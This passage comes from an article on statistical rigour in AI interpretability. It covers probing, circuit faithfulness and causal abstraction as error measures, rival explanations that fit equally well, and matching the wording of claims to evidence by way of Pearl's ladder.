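error(*e*) = the weighted average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

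Several familiar measures fit this scheme:

| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | What is the label, given the activations? | Linear classifiers | Share of wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output? | Parts of the network, with the rest removed | Difference between the outputs |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after a swap? | Ways to align an algorithm with the network's states | 1 − IIA |

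If even the best explanation has a large error, the admissible set is wrong for this network. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, more data won't separate them, and the researcher should report all of them. In the mirrored example, the researcher should report that either pathway is enough. Dropping questions can't break a tie, because any explanation that answers the full list perfectly also answers the shorter list perfectly.

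Under this scheme, researchers can still choose questions or candidates that favour a preferred explanation. They only have to state the choice, so that readers can see it as an assumption. The scheme is not meant for exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### Do rival explanations matter?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also considers objections to this programme. Some people expect better methods to solve these problems without statistics, but many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Realists need identifiability more than anyone, because evidence that fits two algorithms cannot show which one the network uses. The mirrored example is a problem for people who rely on simplicity. People who treat explanations purely as descriptive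 statistics have to give up claims such as "this component carries out this step", because those claims are about what would happen if somebody changed the component.

Pragmatists have the best case for not worrying that another explanation would do as well, since they, like instrumentalists, judge an explanation by its usefulness. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. Unlike the two formulations, the circuits with L only and with R only disagree as soon as someone forces one of the units, which matters to a pragmatist who wants to repair or edit a network. Usefulness should also be compared against a null model, since the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues kept near random directions were about as good for editing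 facts as normal ones.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues address the same problem by looking at how claims are worded. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

The lowest level of evidence is association. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The next level is intervention, such as replacing the activations and measuring how often the model refuses. The result covers only the conditions tested, and the effect may not hold for new attempts to get around the refusals. The highest level is counterfactual questions about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered. An answer holds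 for that prompt and doesn't extend to others without a further model of how the network works.

Evidence from a higher rung of the ladder doesn't by itself make an explanation unique. Each of the mirrored circuits passes an intervention that removes the other unit. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish two faults in a claim. Its evidence may come from too low a rung, or it may come from the right rung but fit several explanations.

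Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Typical examples were using "encodes" to describe the result of an intervention, and writing "the circuit" when the researchers had found one circuit that worked. The figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, since the annotators had to decide for themselves what level of claim each verb made. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

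They also argue that how unique a claim must be depends on its use. Classifying inputs requires knowing the activations only up to a transformation that preserves straight-line boundaries. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the right group of dimensions, so the reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found could be enough, even though the individual features were not reproducible. Editing a single fact requires the individual directions, so a researcher may change the wrong thing if rival explanations fit equally well.
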